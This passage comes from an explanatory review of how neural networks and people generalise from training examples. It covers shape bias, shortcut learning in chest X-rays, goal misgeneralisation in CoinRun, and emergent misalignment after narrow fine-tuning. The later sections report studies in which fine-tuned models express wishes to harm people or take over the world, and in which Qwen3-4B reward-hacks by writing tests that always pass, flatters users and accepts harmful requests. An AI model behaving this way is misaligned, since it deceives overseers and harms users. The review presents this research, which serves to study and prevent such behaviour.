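Caglar and colleagues also tested three groups of networks trained on distorted pictures. In two of them, the strength was lower than people's, at 2.5 to 3 points, but the breadth was also lower, at 50% to 58%. In the third group, the strength was about the same as in the standard networks. Fifteen newer systems also differed from people. One was CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on images and text, which is among the most human-like by error consistency. A person and a model can score highly on that measure even when they give different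 wrong answers.

Breadth is the less reliable measure. It counts even the smallest difference, so it tends to rise with the number of answers. Caglar and colleagues found lower values for individual people than for the whole group. The difference in strength is more convincing because it also held for individuals. Each person averaged between 2.4 and 4.3 points, compared with 12 to 15 for the standard networks and some of those trained on distorted pictures.

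### Networks that match people on solid shape

The results so far come mostly from networks that learned from separate images. A person sees the same chair from many positions and can sense how far away it is, which provides information about shape that unrelated photographs lack. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tested networks whose training was somewhat closer to this experience. The networks received several images of a scene from different positions and learned to predict where each camera was and how far away each point was.

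The task was to find the odd one out of three pictures, where two showed the same object from different angles and the third showed a different object. More than 300 people gave about 25,000 answers about chairs, cars and abstract shapes with no name. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, people averaged 78.9% and the network VGGT scored 83.0%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. DINOv2, a network trained on single images, scored 28.5%.

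VGGT had no training on this task. The researchers gave it the pictures in pairs and recorded the confidence of its depth predictions, which should be higher when both pictures show the same object. They then chose the picture whose pairs had the lowest confidence.

People also did worse on trials where VGGT was less confident, getting 63% right where it was least sure and 92.5% right where it was most sure. They took about a second longer on trials that VGGT could solve only in its later layers. But these patterns are clearest when averaged over groups of trials. Once the researchers controlled for VGGT's confidence, the correlation on individual trials between the layer at which it solved the trial and people's response times was only 0.16. The researchers acknowledge that the resemblance may mean some trials are harder for any method.

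VGGT uses DINOv2 to process its images, but its improvement over DINOv2 may not come entirely from training on many views, because the two were tested differently. DINOv2 received each picture separately and the researchers compared the results, whereas VGGT processed two pictures together. Training on multiple views can evidently be part of a system that matches people, but it doesn't guarantee a match, since three other networks trained this way fell short.

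The odd-one-out task also doesn't show whether VGGT would call the elephant-skinned cat a cat, because it doesn't involve naming. The counter-evidence on naming objects comes from *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, which reports that recent models matched or exceeded people's accuracy. This was especially true of *vision transformers*, whose design lets them relate any part of a picture to any other, and of CoCa, a model trained on images and text. The conditions also had the same order of difficulty for CoCa as for the largest group of people.

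### Training data or architecture

Researchers disagree about whether better training data will close the gap. In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues that texture bias comes from the architecture of purely feed-forward convolutional networks, which pass information in only one direction. He thinks more data won't remove the bias, and that networks need new designs that can combine information from the whole picture. Kayyam works at BrainChip, which makes AI chips.

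The 2018 retraining experiment is hard to reconcile with the strong version of this claim, because it produced a large change in shape bias with the same convolutional design. Lonnqvist and colleagues similarly trained a small convolutional network on fragmented pictures and found that it followed shape in cue conflicts more often than the network trained on repainted photographs, though it became slightly worse at recognising ordinary colour pictures. Across their full set of networks, architecture mattered less on average than the amount of training data.

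But a better score on cue conflicts doesn't prove that a network perceives the whole shape. The network trained on repainted photographs did better with line segments than with dots, but its advantage was barely half of people's, so it had learned to prefer shape without acquiring a human-like ability to join contours. Kayyam's position is more plausible as a claim about this ability than as one about the choice between "cat" and "elephant".

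There is also direct evidence that design matters. Santa Fe Institute's *Do deep learning models recognize 3D shapes* describes a March 2026 study in which researchers removed components of such models to see which produced human-like behaviour. The critical component was hierarchical abstraction, which combines details into progressively larger parts. VGGT can't settle the dispute, because it differs from the older convolutional networks in both training and architecture.

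Training data therefore appear to explain much of the preference for texture and much of the difficulty with broken outlines. But the evidence on amounts of data is mostly correlational, and networks trained on billions of images often differ in other ways from those trained on fewer. The kind of picture may matter as much as the number. Lonnqvist and colleagues point out that photographers usually choose a clear view, so photographs from the internet contain fewer partly hidden objects than people see in daily life.

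A shortage of data less easily explains why models struggle with isolated silhouettes and why their errors are concentrated in a few categories. Both problems persist in models trained on images and text, which typically learn from very large collections. Researchers can also train networks directly on people's judgements of similarity, but that adds human guidance as well as data.

### Children and a network learn new categories

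All of these networks learned from far more pictures than anyone would use to teach a child a new word. The February 2026 study by Qiu and Leong comes closer to how a child is taught a word, because the children and the convolutional network in it learned each category from only six pairs of pictures. The children did better on categories defined by shape, and the network did better on those defined by size.

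The study also varied how easy the pictures were to compare. In a *high-alignment* pair showing a member and a non-member of the category, the two pictures differed only in the feature that defined the category. In a *low-alignment* pair they differed in other ways too, so a large and a small object might also have different colours and shapes. After the six pairs, the children picked out the category members from 12 new pictures. The researchers trained the network 20 times from different random starting points and averaged the results:

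| Defining feature and alignment | Children, 1 labelled pair | Children, 6 labelled pairs | Network, 1 labelled pair | Network, 6 labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, high | 100% | 96% | 53% | 80% |
| Shape, low | 79% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Size, high | 69% | 100% | 91% | 90% |
| Size, low | 56% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Pattern, high | 100% | 100% | 68% | 90% |
| Pattern, low | 81% | 82% | 72% | 93% |

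For shape, one label was enough for the children when the pictures were easy to compare. The network was near chance after one label and improved to 80% after six, but only with high alignment. For size with low alignment, the children were near chance even with every pair labelled, while the network made no mistakes.

Each of the children's figures comes from only about eight children, so a change of ten points in one row means little. The difference between shape and size is much larger and agrees with older studies of how children extend names. Across all conditions, extra labels didn't reliably improve the children's scores. The children probably assumed from the start that a new name refers to shape, so extra labels were unnecessary when that assumption was right and didn't help much when it was wrong.

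Alignment mattered more to the children, whose accuracy was about 20 points lower with low-alignment pairs. Pairs that isolate the relevant feature may therefore help a child most, while extra labels may help a network more, at least for categories based on shape or pattern.

Networks may still be able to learn the children's assumption. Qiu and Leong cite earlier work in which simple networks acquired a shape bias from a handful of examples, and they suggest testing pretraining next. A network that had already learned many categories defined by shape might well do better on the "modi" and the other objects.

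### A shortcut in chest X-rays

A child who assumes that a new name applies to things of the same shape will sometimes be wrong, but an adult can often see why. A shortcut is harder to notice when it uses something people would never consider. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, describes a network that learned partly from signs of which hospital had taken an X-ray.

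One study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network of hospitals. A neural network trained on the Mount Sinai and NIH images could therefore do well by identifying the hospital and predicting pneumonia whenever the image came from Mount Sinai.

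The researchers measured performance with the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease receives a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. More than 90% of the pneumonia cases in the combined data came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image therefore produced an AUC of 0.861, without any information about a patient's lungs.

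Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it got more than 99.9% of the images right. When they mapped the parts of the picture that influenced its answers, the corners stood out. In some images, the network had detected a small metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark the left or right side.

A radiologist knows that the token has nothing to do with pneumonia and would ignore it. But a clinician using the pneumonia network would have seen only a probability of disease, with no sign that it was based partly on the hospital's practices rather than the patient's lungs. That probability would usually have been a good guide, because patients at Mount Sinai were more likely to have pneumonia.

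The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals that had supplied its training data, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The size of this drop is uncertain because the Indiana collection contained only about 40 pneumonia cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the Indiana AUC ran from 0.745 to 0.885. Differences in patients or equipment could also have contributed to the drop.

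The researchers therefore changed the training data while keeping the hospitals the same. When they selected images so that both hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the two training hospitals. When they made the disease ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's score rose on images from those two hospitals but not on images from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network had learned to use the hospital as a clue because the disease rates differed.

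A test at another hospital exposes such a shortcut only if the clue stops working there. It also helps to calculate the AUC separately for each hospital, because a network that had learned only to recognise the hospital would give all the patients in one hospital the same score, and its AUC there would be 0.5.

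## What models learn from narrow training examples

The pneumonia network performed the intended task in an unintended way. A system that learns to act can also become good at pursuing an aim that nobody gave it. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries out actions, and training strengthens those that bring a numerical reward. The reward serves the same purpose as labels in other training, and several rules can fit it equally well.

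### An agent that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on computer-generated levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

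The coin was at the end of every training level, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward. The new levels had the same kinds of obstacles, and the agents could still avoid them. Only the coin's position had changed, so following one rule no longer meant following the other.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, and consider it potentially more dangerous because a capable system can do more damage in pursuit of the wrong aim. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path τ through a level:

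p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The left side is the probability of that path averaged over agents that each pursue some goal, and the right side is its probability averaged over policies that aren't optimised for anything. An agent's goal has misgeneralised if, in the new levels, the inequality holds on average but the agent's reward is low.

The share of coins collected can be misleading on its own, because an agent that ignores coins will still sometimes run into one. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

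"Goal" here describes what the agent does, and doesn't imply that it recognised the coin and preferred the wall. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. Letting the agent ask a supervisor for help improved its results, but methods that used its internal state to decide when to ask triggered a request only after the agent had made a mistake.

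Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralisation requires two conditions. The training levels must vary enough for the agent to acquire robust skills, and some other aim must coincide with the intended one in training but not afterwards. Which aim the agent learns depends on its inductive bias, and they expect agents to favour aims that are simpler or that bring more frequent feedback.

Another of their experiments shows such a bias. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time, so it generalised by colour instead of shape. Both choices fit the training, and the researchers call the result a mistake only if the agent was supposed to collect lines. The children who extended new names by shape might have chosen the red line, but they did not do this task.

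In a third game, the agent had to collect keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were useless.

A few informative examples can prevent the error. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level. This was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in new levels, even far outside that range.

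### Insecure code and old bird names

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far beyond that task. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes experiments in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model also expressed desires to harm people or take over the world, though the training examples had nothing to do with either. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, where "misaligned" means acting on harmful aims or values that the model's developers did not intend.

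The most informative comparison keeps the code the same but changes the user's prompts to ask explicitly for insecure code. Training on these examples no longer makes the model broadly misaligned, so the effect depends on the request as well as the code.

Developers can use this deliberately by adding a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. This technique is called *inoculation prompting*, but its protection is incomplete. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by Dubiński and colleagues that an inoculated model can still misbehave when a later prompt resembles its training prompts.

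Even harmless examples can have broad effects. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to respond to requests for a bird's name with one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer in use, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". The model then answered questions on other subjects as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues mention an answer that the United States has 38 states. That was true from 1876 to 1889, decades after Audubon's book, so the model had learned something more general than the book's date.

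The effect depends heavily on the model. Betley and colleagues found it much weaker in open-weight models. Clarke and colleagues trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it, on 600 examples with the old names alone, and at most 10% of the models' answers to general questions sounded nineteenth-century.

All three cases have the structure of the number game, because the training examples never include a case on which the two rules disagree:

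| Training examples | Narrow or intended rule | Another rule that fits | A case that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is always at the right-hand end | Get the coin | Run to the right | The coin is in the middle |
| Coding requests answered with insecure code | Write insecure code | Act like someone who means harm | A question unrelated to code |
| Requests for a bird answered with old names | Use old names for birds | Answer as if in the nineteenth century | "How many states are there?" |

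Marks and colleagues argue that a person who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious, and that one who uses archaic bird names is more likely to believe the US has 38 states. People who read the training examples might well draw the same conclusions about whoever wrote the answers, but the argument rests on plausibility, without data from such readers. Researchers could easily collect some by showing people a sample of the answers and asking how the same author would answer questions on other subjects.

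Even if people and models made the same inference, they might act on it differently. Someone hired to list birds by their old names could decide that the list came from the nineteenth century and still tell a colleague that there are 50 states, because people can keep what they infer about an author separate from how they answer questions themselves. Training on the old names changed the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated questions as well as the names it gave birds.

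### Why narrow training spreads

In the *persona selection model* described by Marks and colleagues, a language model learns during pretraining to represent many kinds of characters, or *personas*, because it has to predict what comes next in novels, speeches and forum arguments. Later training refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. Each new training example is evidence about that assistant. An example in which the assistant adds a vulnerability to code without being asked makes it more probable that the assistant is malicious or sarcastic. If the user asked for the vulnerability, the example is evidence only that the assistant follows instructions.

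This explanation is the Bayesian account of the number game, with characters in place of number rules. It also applies when the training data contains no demonstrations of the behaviour. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

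Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, are unsure how complete their account is. One weakness is that after an experiment, one can usually think of a character who would have behaved as the model did. Evidence from inside the models helps because it doesn't depend on finding a character that fits the result. In a study of GPT-4o, OpenAI found patterns of internal activity that were associated with misaligned personas and became more active in emergently misaligned models. Strengthening one of these patterns made the model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so. Anthropic has also identified patterns that control character traits, which it calls persona vectors.

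OpenAI also found that a small amount of further fine-tuning could reverse the misalignment, even with data unrelated to the original examples. This makes sense if the first round of training mainly changed which existing character the model drew on, since a new character built piece by piece would probably take more work to undo.

Another explanation, which doesn't involve characters, is that the effects of training may spread because a model uses much of the same internal machinery to process different requests, so a change made for one affects the others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning. They found that the changes for the training prompts overlapped to a moderate or high degree with those for unrelated test prompts.

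Their study also found that the misalignment was broad but uneven across questions, and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning could partly predict how it would later score on particular ones. Its answers to some questions were apparently more susceptible from the start, which is a reason not to picture the model as changing from one character to another all at once.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning schedule to look for a fine-tuned model that fitted the training examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore tend to change behaviour broadly, but their search doesn't prove that a narrow change is impossible. Two later studies produced narrower changes by altering the training more directly.

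The two accounts are compatible, because a persona could be one of the things that different requests share. If personas matter most, the extent of the spread should depend on which character the training prompt brings out, but if shared machinery matters most, it should depend on which parts of the network the training changes. There is some evidence for each.

### How a reward for one personality spread goblins

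OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a case in ChatGPT, which let users choose between several personalities. One, called Nerdy, had instructions to be playful and enthusiastic, and the reward used to train it favoured metaphors with creatures in them. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other answers to the same problem.

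ChatGPT's Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response of the other personalities combined. The remaining third came from conversations where nobody had asked for Nerdy. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only when those instructions were present. OpenAI attributes the goblin mentions outside Nerdy to transfer from the Nerdy training.

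Transfer probably wasn't the only cause. Some of the models' own answers went back into later training data, so a habit that had spread a little could reinforce itself. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of goblins.

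In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested when a habit stays tied to the instructions that accompanied it in training. They used 15 *system prompts*, the standing instructions that precede a user's message, and four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning concisely, flattering the user, and *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They fine-tuned 120 models, one for each combination of prompt, behaviour and base model (Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B).

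The researchers took a behaviour's rate under the training prompt and subtracted its average rate under the other prompts. If a model mentions goblins in 60% of answers under its training prompt and 10% under the others, the difference is 50 percentage points and the behaviour is narrow. A difference near zero means the behaviour has spread to the other prompts.

They hypothesise that a model has a default persona, the one it uses without special instructions, and that this persona also influences its behaviour under other prompts. If so, the effects of training under a prompt that brings out a similar persona should spread widely to other prompts. To measure similarity, they averaged the model's internal activity under each prompt across 10,000 web texts and calculated its distance from the average under the default prompt. They did this before any fine-tuning, so the distances were a prediction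 of how widely the effects would spread.

Habits tended to be narrower when the distance was greater. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues say that its strength varied between behaviours, and that developers can use the distance to rank prompts but not to predict how far a particular habit will spread.

They also changed the distance deliberately. Before teaching a new behaviour under a prompt called Playful Mentor, they trained the model to respond under that prompt as it would by default. The difference then fell from 18.5 points to about zero for reward hacking, from 26.0 to 5.6 for flattery, and only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins.

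These results are good evidence that the training context matters, but distance from the default can't be the whole explanation. In one control, the researchers trained the model to give similar answers under two unrelated prompts. This left Playful Mentor's distance from the default almost unchanged, but the difference for flattery fell from 26.0 to 16.9 points, and the difference for reward hacking rose from 18.5 to 26.0. Apparently, almost any extra training can change how far a habit learned afterwards spreads.

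Zhao and colleagues then tried to confine a habit to its training prompt. They added a penalty for any change in how the model responds under the default prompt. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, trained under "You are a helpful assistant":

| Behaviour | Penalty | Rate under the training prompt | Average rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | No | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Mentioning goblins | Yes | 61.0% | 4.5% |
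| Reward hacking | No | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Reward hacking | Yes | 74.2% | 10.7% |

A similar penalty also worked in reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B could get full marks on programming problems by supplying its own test that always passed. After ordinary training, it did this in 42% to 55% of its answers, depending on the prompt, and in 53.6% when the prompt prohibited it. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under every prompt, and the model kept most of its gain in accuracy. With inoculation prompting, the rate was between 23% and 45%. The experiment tested one small model and one scoring flaw, so other models may respond differently.

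### Predicting how far a trait will spread

Ideally, a developer could estimate how far a behaviour will spread to other subjects by testing the model on the subject of its training data. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or to flatter users who asked about law or medicine. They then had another language model judge each model's answers on other subjects, such as cooking or home repairs, and counted how often the same behaviour appeared.

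They found an approximately straight line after converting both rates with the *probit* function, Φ⁻¹, which expresses a percentage as a number of standard deviations on a bell curve:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Suppose α is −1 and β is 0.5 for some pair of subjects. A model that gives unsafe advice in 50% of its medical answers should then do so in about 16% of its answers on the other subject. When the medical rate is 84%, the predicted rate on the other subject is 31%, and when it is 97.7%, the prediction is 50%. With a smaller slope β, the rate on the other subject rises more slowly as the model learns the trait.

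For each of the 14 pairs of subjects in their main analysis, one line fitted to all five models explained at least 90% of the variation (R² of 0.9 or more). But when the researchers left out one model and predicted its rates from the others, the median R² was 0.94 for flattery and only 0.67 for unsafe advice. One model, OLMo-3-7B, had a slope of 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, while the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. A developer who relied on the shared line could be badly wrong about a model like this.

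The line also has to come from measurements, so researchers can predict unsafe answers about cooking only if someone has already tested other fine-tuned models on cooking. The method saves effort on later models, but it can't reveal an effect on a subject that nobody thought to test.

Common ways of restraining training hardly changed the slopes. These included *weight decay*, which discourages large parameter values, and *low-rank adaptation*, which restricts the form of the changes. They reduced the trait's spread to other subjects mainly by making the model learn less of it on the training subject too. Changing only three consecutive layers near the end of the network had a larger effect. The slope from medical advice to home repairs was 0.37 when training changed only the last three layers and 0.63 when it changed only the first three.

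This supports the idea that where the network changes helps determine how far a behaviour spreads. But flattery spread almost completely wherever the training took place, and Mukherjee and colleagues have no explanation for the effect on unsafe advice. When they added the unsafe pattern directly to a model's internal activity, the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, and the slopes showed no consistent trend with depth.

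Zhao and colleagues' penalty confined habits that these general restraints didn't, probably because it specified where behaviour should stay the same. The two studies also measured spread differently, one across system prompts and the other across subjects. A habit confined to one prompt could still affect every subject discussed under it.

### The same facts in a prompt and in fine-tuning

Fine-tuned models can also generalise too little. A model trained on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" may be unable to say who directed *A Journey Through Time*. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) documents this with invented people. In one test, a small version of GPT-3 was trained to give names from descriptions. It gave the correct name for 99.9% of the descriptions, but the correct description for 0% of the names. When the prompt contained the same kinds of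 facts, GPT-3 models reversed nearly all of them.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made the comparison more systematically in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They gave the model the same information either by fine-tuning or in a prompt. The training sentences always put the name before the description for some of the invented celebrities and used both orders for others. To test the model, the researchers gave it a description from the first group and asked it to choose among four names.

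With the facts in its prompt, Gemini answered almost perfectly. After fine-tuning, it was right almost 0% of the time, much worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Whatever the question, it chose names that had followed a description in training, and the correct names had never followed one. The model had learned which names come at the end of a sentence, a shortcut that worked on every training example.

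Prompts had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning when the statements used nonsense words, perhaps because such words make a long prompt harder to process. Lampinen and colleagues made up statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and tested whether the model would conclude that glon are less dangerous than femp. On simple syllogisms, fine-tuning did better than chance and prompts did much better still.

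Another dataset contained connected facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, again with invented words. This time, fine-tuning produced some correct reversals. Other facts may have helped, since a model that has learned that eagles have wings can also infer from that that eagles are birds. When the training data gave only a category's parent category, neither method worked out the consequences well.

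To remedy this, the researchers had a language model read the training material in its prompt and write down rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the expanded data often worked better than putting the original facts in a prompt. The facts already implied the added statements, but writing them out let the fine-tuned model use them.

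All the main results come from one model, which is now old, and the largest prompts contained only an eighth of the documents. Lampinen and colleagues expect the pattern to hold in other models, because other researchers have found both the failure after fine-tuning and the success with prompts in several of them.

Training on a few hundred bird names can change how a model answers questions about geography, while training on thousands of sentences about celebrities doesn't teach it to reverse any of those sentences. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning makes certain kinds of output more likely. A change in tone or character can then show up in any answer, but reversing a fact requires the model to produce a particular name in a position where it never appeared in training. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

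### What to test before using a fine-tuned model

Anyone who fine-tunes a model should keep the original and ask both models the same questions. Otherwise, a fault the original already had can look like an effect of the fine-tuning, just as a CoinRun agent can look successful when it collects coins by accident.

A test set held back from the training data usually has the same accidental regularities, so testers should include cases where cues that coincided in training conflict, such as a game level with the coin in the middle when it was always at the end in training. They should also test subjects unrelated to the training, with some open questions about the model's aims, advice to people in difficulty and basic facts about the present. If the model has to know new facts, testers should check each one in both directions, such as asking who wrote a book and what book that person wrote.

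Tests should also vary the system prompt, because a model can behave well under a neutral prompt and badly under one that resembles its training. They should include the exact training prompt, rewordings of it, no system prompt, and an instruction prohibiting the unwanted behaviour, which shows whether an instruction could serve as a safeguard. Qwen3-4B accepted no harmful requests before Zhao and colleagues trained it to accept them. Afterwards it accepted 100%, and a system prompt telling it to refuse reduced this only to 26.2%.

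Detecting rare faults takes many test questions. If a model misbehaves in 1% of its answers, there is still about a 5% chance that 300 independent questions will produce no bad answers. Sampling several answers to each question helps, but 300 answers to ten questions test a much narrower range of inputs than answers to 300 different questions.

A developer should repeat the tests after every round of training, even on an apparently unrelated task. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins when it had no system prompt, then trained it to flatter users under other prompts. The flattery spread further than it would have without the goblin training. The gap between the flattery rate under the training prompt and the rate under other prompts was 7.4 points, compared with 20.7 without the goblin training.

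## How people predict where a model will succeed

Most people don't test a model that thoroughly before they use it. They ask it a few questions and guess from the answers what else it can do. The person is now the learner, and the model's right and wrong answers are the examples. As with 2 and 8, many rules fit the examples. A model that solves two algebra problems may be good at all mathematics, only at algebra, or only at problems like those in textbooks.

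### The human generalisation function

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes how people predict a model's success with a *human generalisation function*, b(x | x′, f). This is the probability that a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to another question, x′.

The researchers asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly. They then showed each person how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, covering subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles. The researchers didn't name any model, so people's estimates reflect what they expect of language models in general.

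In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most people didn't change their estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and mostly used those pairs in later rounds. Because of this selection, the full set of 18,972 examples overstates how often people change their estimates.

BERT could predict fairly well which pairs of questions changed people's minds, with an AUC of 0.81, where guessing would give 0.5. Predictions based only on whether the model people were judging got its first answer right scored 0.60, and adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. People therefore respond in consistent ways to what the questions are about. GPT-4 scored only 0.64, but it had ten examples in its prompt while BERT had trained on more than 18,000, so this doesn't show that larger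 models contain less information about how people generalise.

Wrong answers change people's expectations of a model more than right ones do. For random pairs of questions, BERT's predicted probability of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, it predicted that people would learn little about how a model would do on a hard chemistry question from a correct answer to a basic question about colours, but would be more likely to revise their expectations after a wrong one. This would be sensible if the model were a person, since someone who can't answer the easy question probably can't answer the hard one either.

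### When a better model gives worse results

A benchmark score is an average over a fixed set of questions. In practice, people choose which questions to give a model, and Vafa and colleagues argue that the average should reflect those choices:

performance in use = Σ h(x | f) t(x)

Here t(x) is 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h(x | f) is the share of people's questions to model f that are question x. A more capable model gets more questions right, but people may also ask it different questions because it is more capable.

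Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable problems will probably trust it with single-variable problems too, and get wrong answers. The same user would have given the first model only arithmetic, and all its answers would have been right.

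The cost of mistakes determines how much this matters. Imagine 1,000 questions and two models with these invented results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 1,000 questions | 60% | 80% |
| Questions people entrust to it | 400 | 800 |
| Accuracy on those questions | 95% | 85% |
| Right answers people receive | 380 | 680 |
| Wrong answers people receive | 20 | 120 |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, B is more useful, by 560 points to 360. If a wrong answer does five times as much harm, A is more useful, by 280 to 80. The two are equal when it does three times as much. If people gave B exactly the 800 questions it can answer correctly, B would be the better choice however much harm a wrong answer did.

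Vafa and colleagues prove that this reversal can happen even when one model correctly answers every question the other does, and more. The stronger model always does at least as well on the same questions, but the weaker one can do better when people give the two models different questions. The proof applies to all models except those that are always right or always wrong.

To see whether people's expectations cause this problem, Vafa and colleagues compared eight models, using BERT's predictions in place of people's actual beliefs. They scored how well these predicted beliefs matched each model's answers, giving wrong answers more weight for more cautious users, who need to be surer that a model will be right before relying on it. For a user who needs to be 50% sure, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. It was still best at 90%, but at 99% it came last, with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker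 model, came first, with 0.392. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, α is 99, so a model's score depends almost entirely on the questions it got wrong and is close to 1 minus people's average belief that it would get them right. That average was a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca, with a difference of only a point or two. The score is also scaled so that making fewer mistakes does not improve GPT-4's result. The scores therefore suggest that people would be slightly more overconfident about the questions GPT-4 fails on than about those Alpaca fails on, but not that they would receive more wrong answers from GPT-4.

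Nobody appears to have repeated the study with current models. Models' performance and people's predictions of it have probably both changed since 2024, because models now fail on different questions and people have had more practice with them.

### Projecting human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that the pattern with easy and hard questions arises because people reason about AI as they would about a student, and assume that what is difficult for people is difficult for AI.

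Suppose a strong student solves 99% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80% and 20%. The weak student is 20 times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy problem, but less than three times as likely to fail a hard one. The strong student is 3.5 times as likely as the weak one to solve a hard problem, but only about 1.2 times as likely to solve an easy one. Failures on easy problems and successes on hard ones are therefore the most informative results, as long as the same problems are hard for everyone.

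Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people apply this reasoning to AI, using 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the percentage of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for the average adult. It failed on about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty.

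The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's success on ten problems each, and another 222 to predict a randomly chosen person's success. For every ten-point increase in a problem's difficulty for humans, predicted success fell by about 6.7 points for the person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. People expected ChatGPT to solve around 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, which was too high for the easy ones and too low for the hard ones.

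The decline may be smaller for ChatGPT because people think it is very capable, rather than because they partly doubt that the things people find hard are also hard for ChatGPT. Those who were most optimistic about other people's abilities gave predictions with a similar slope.

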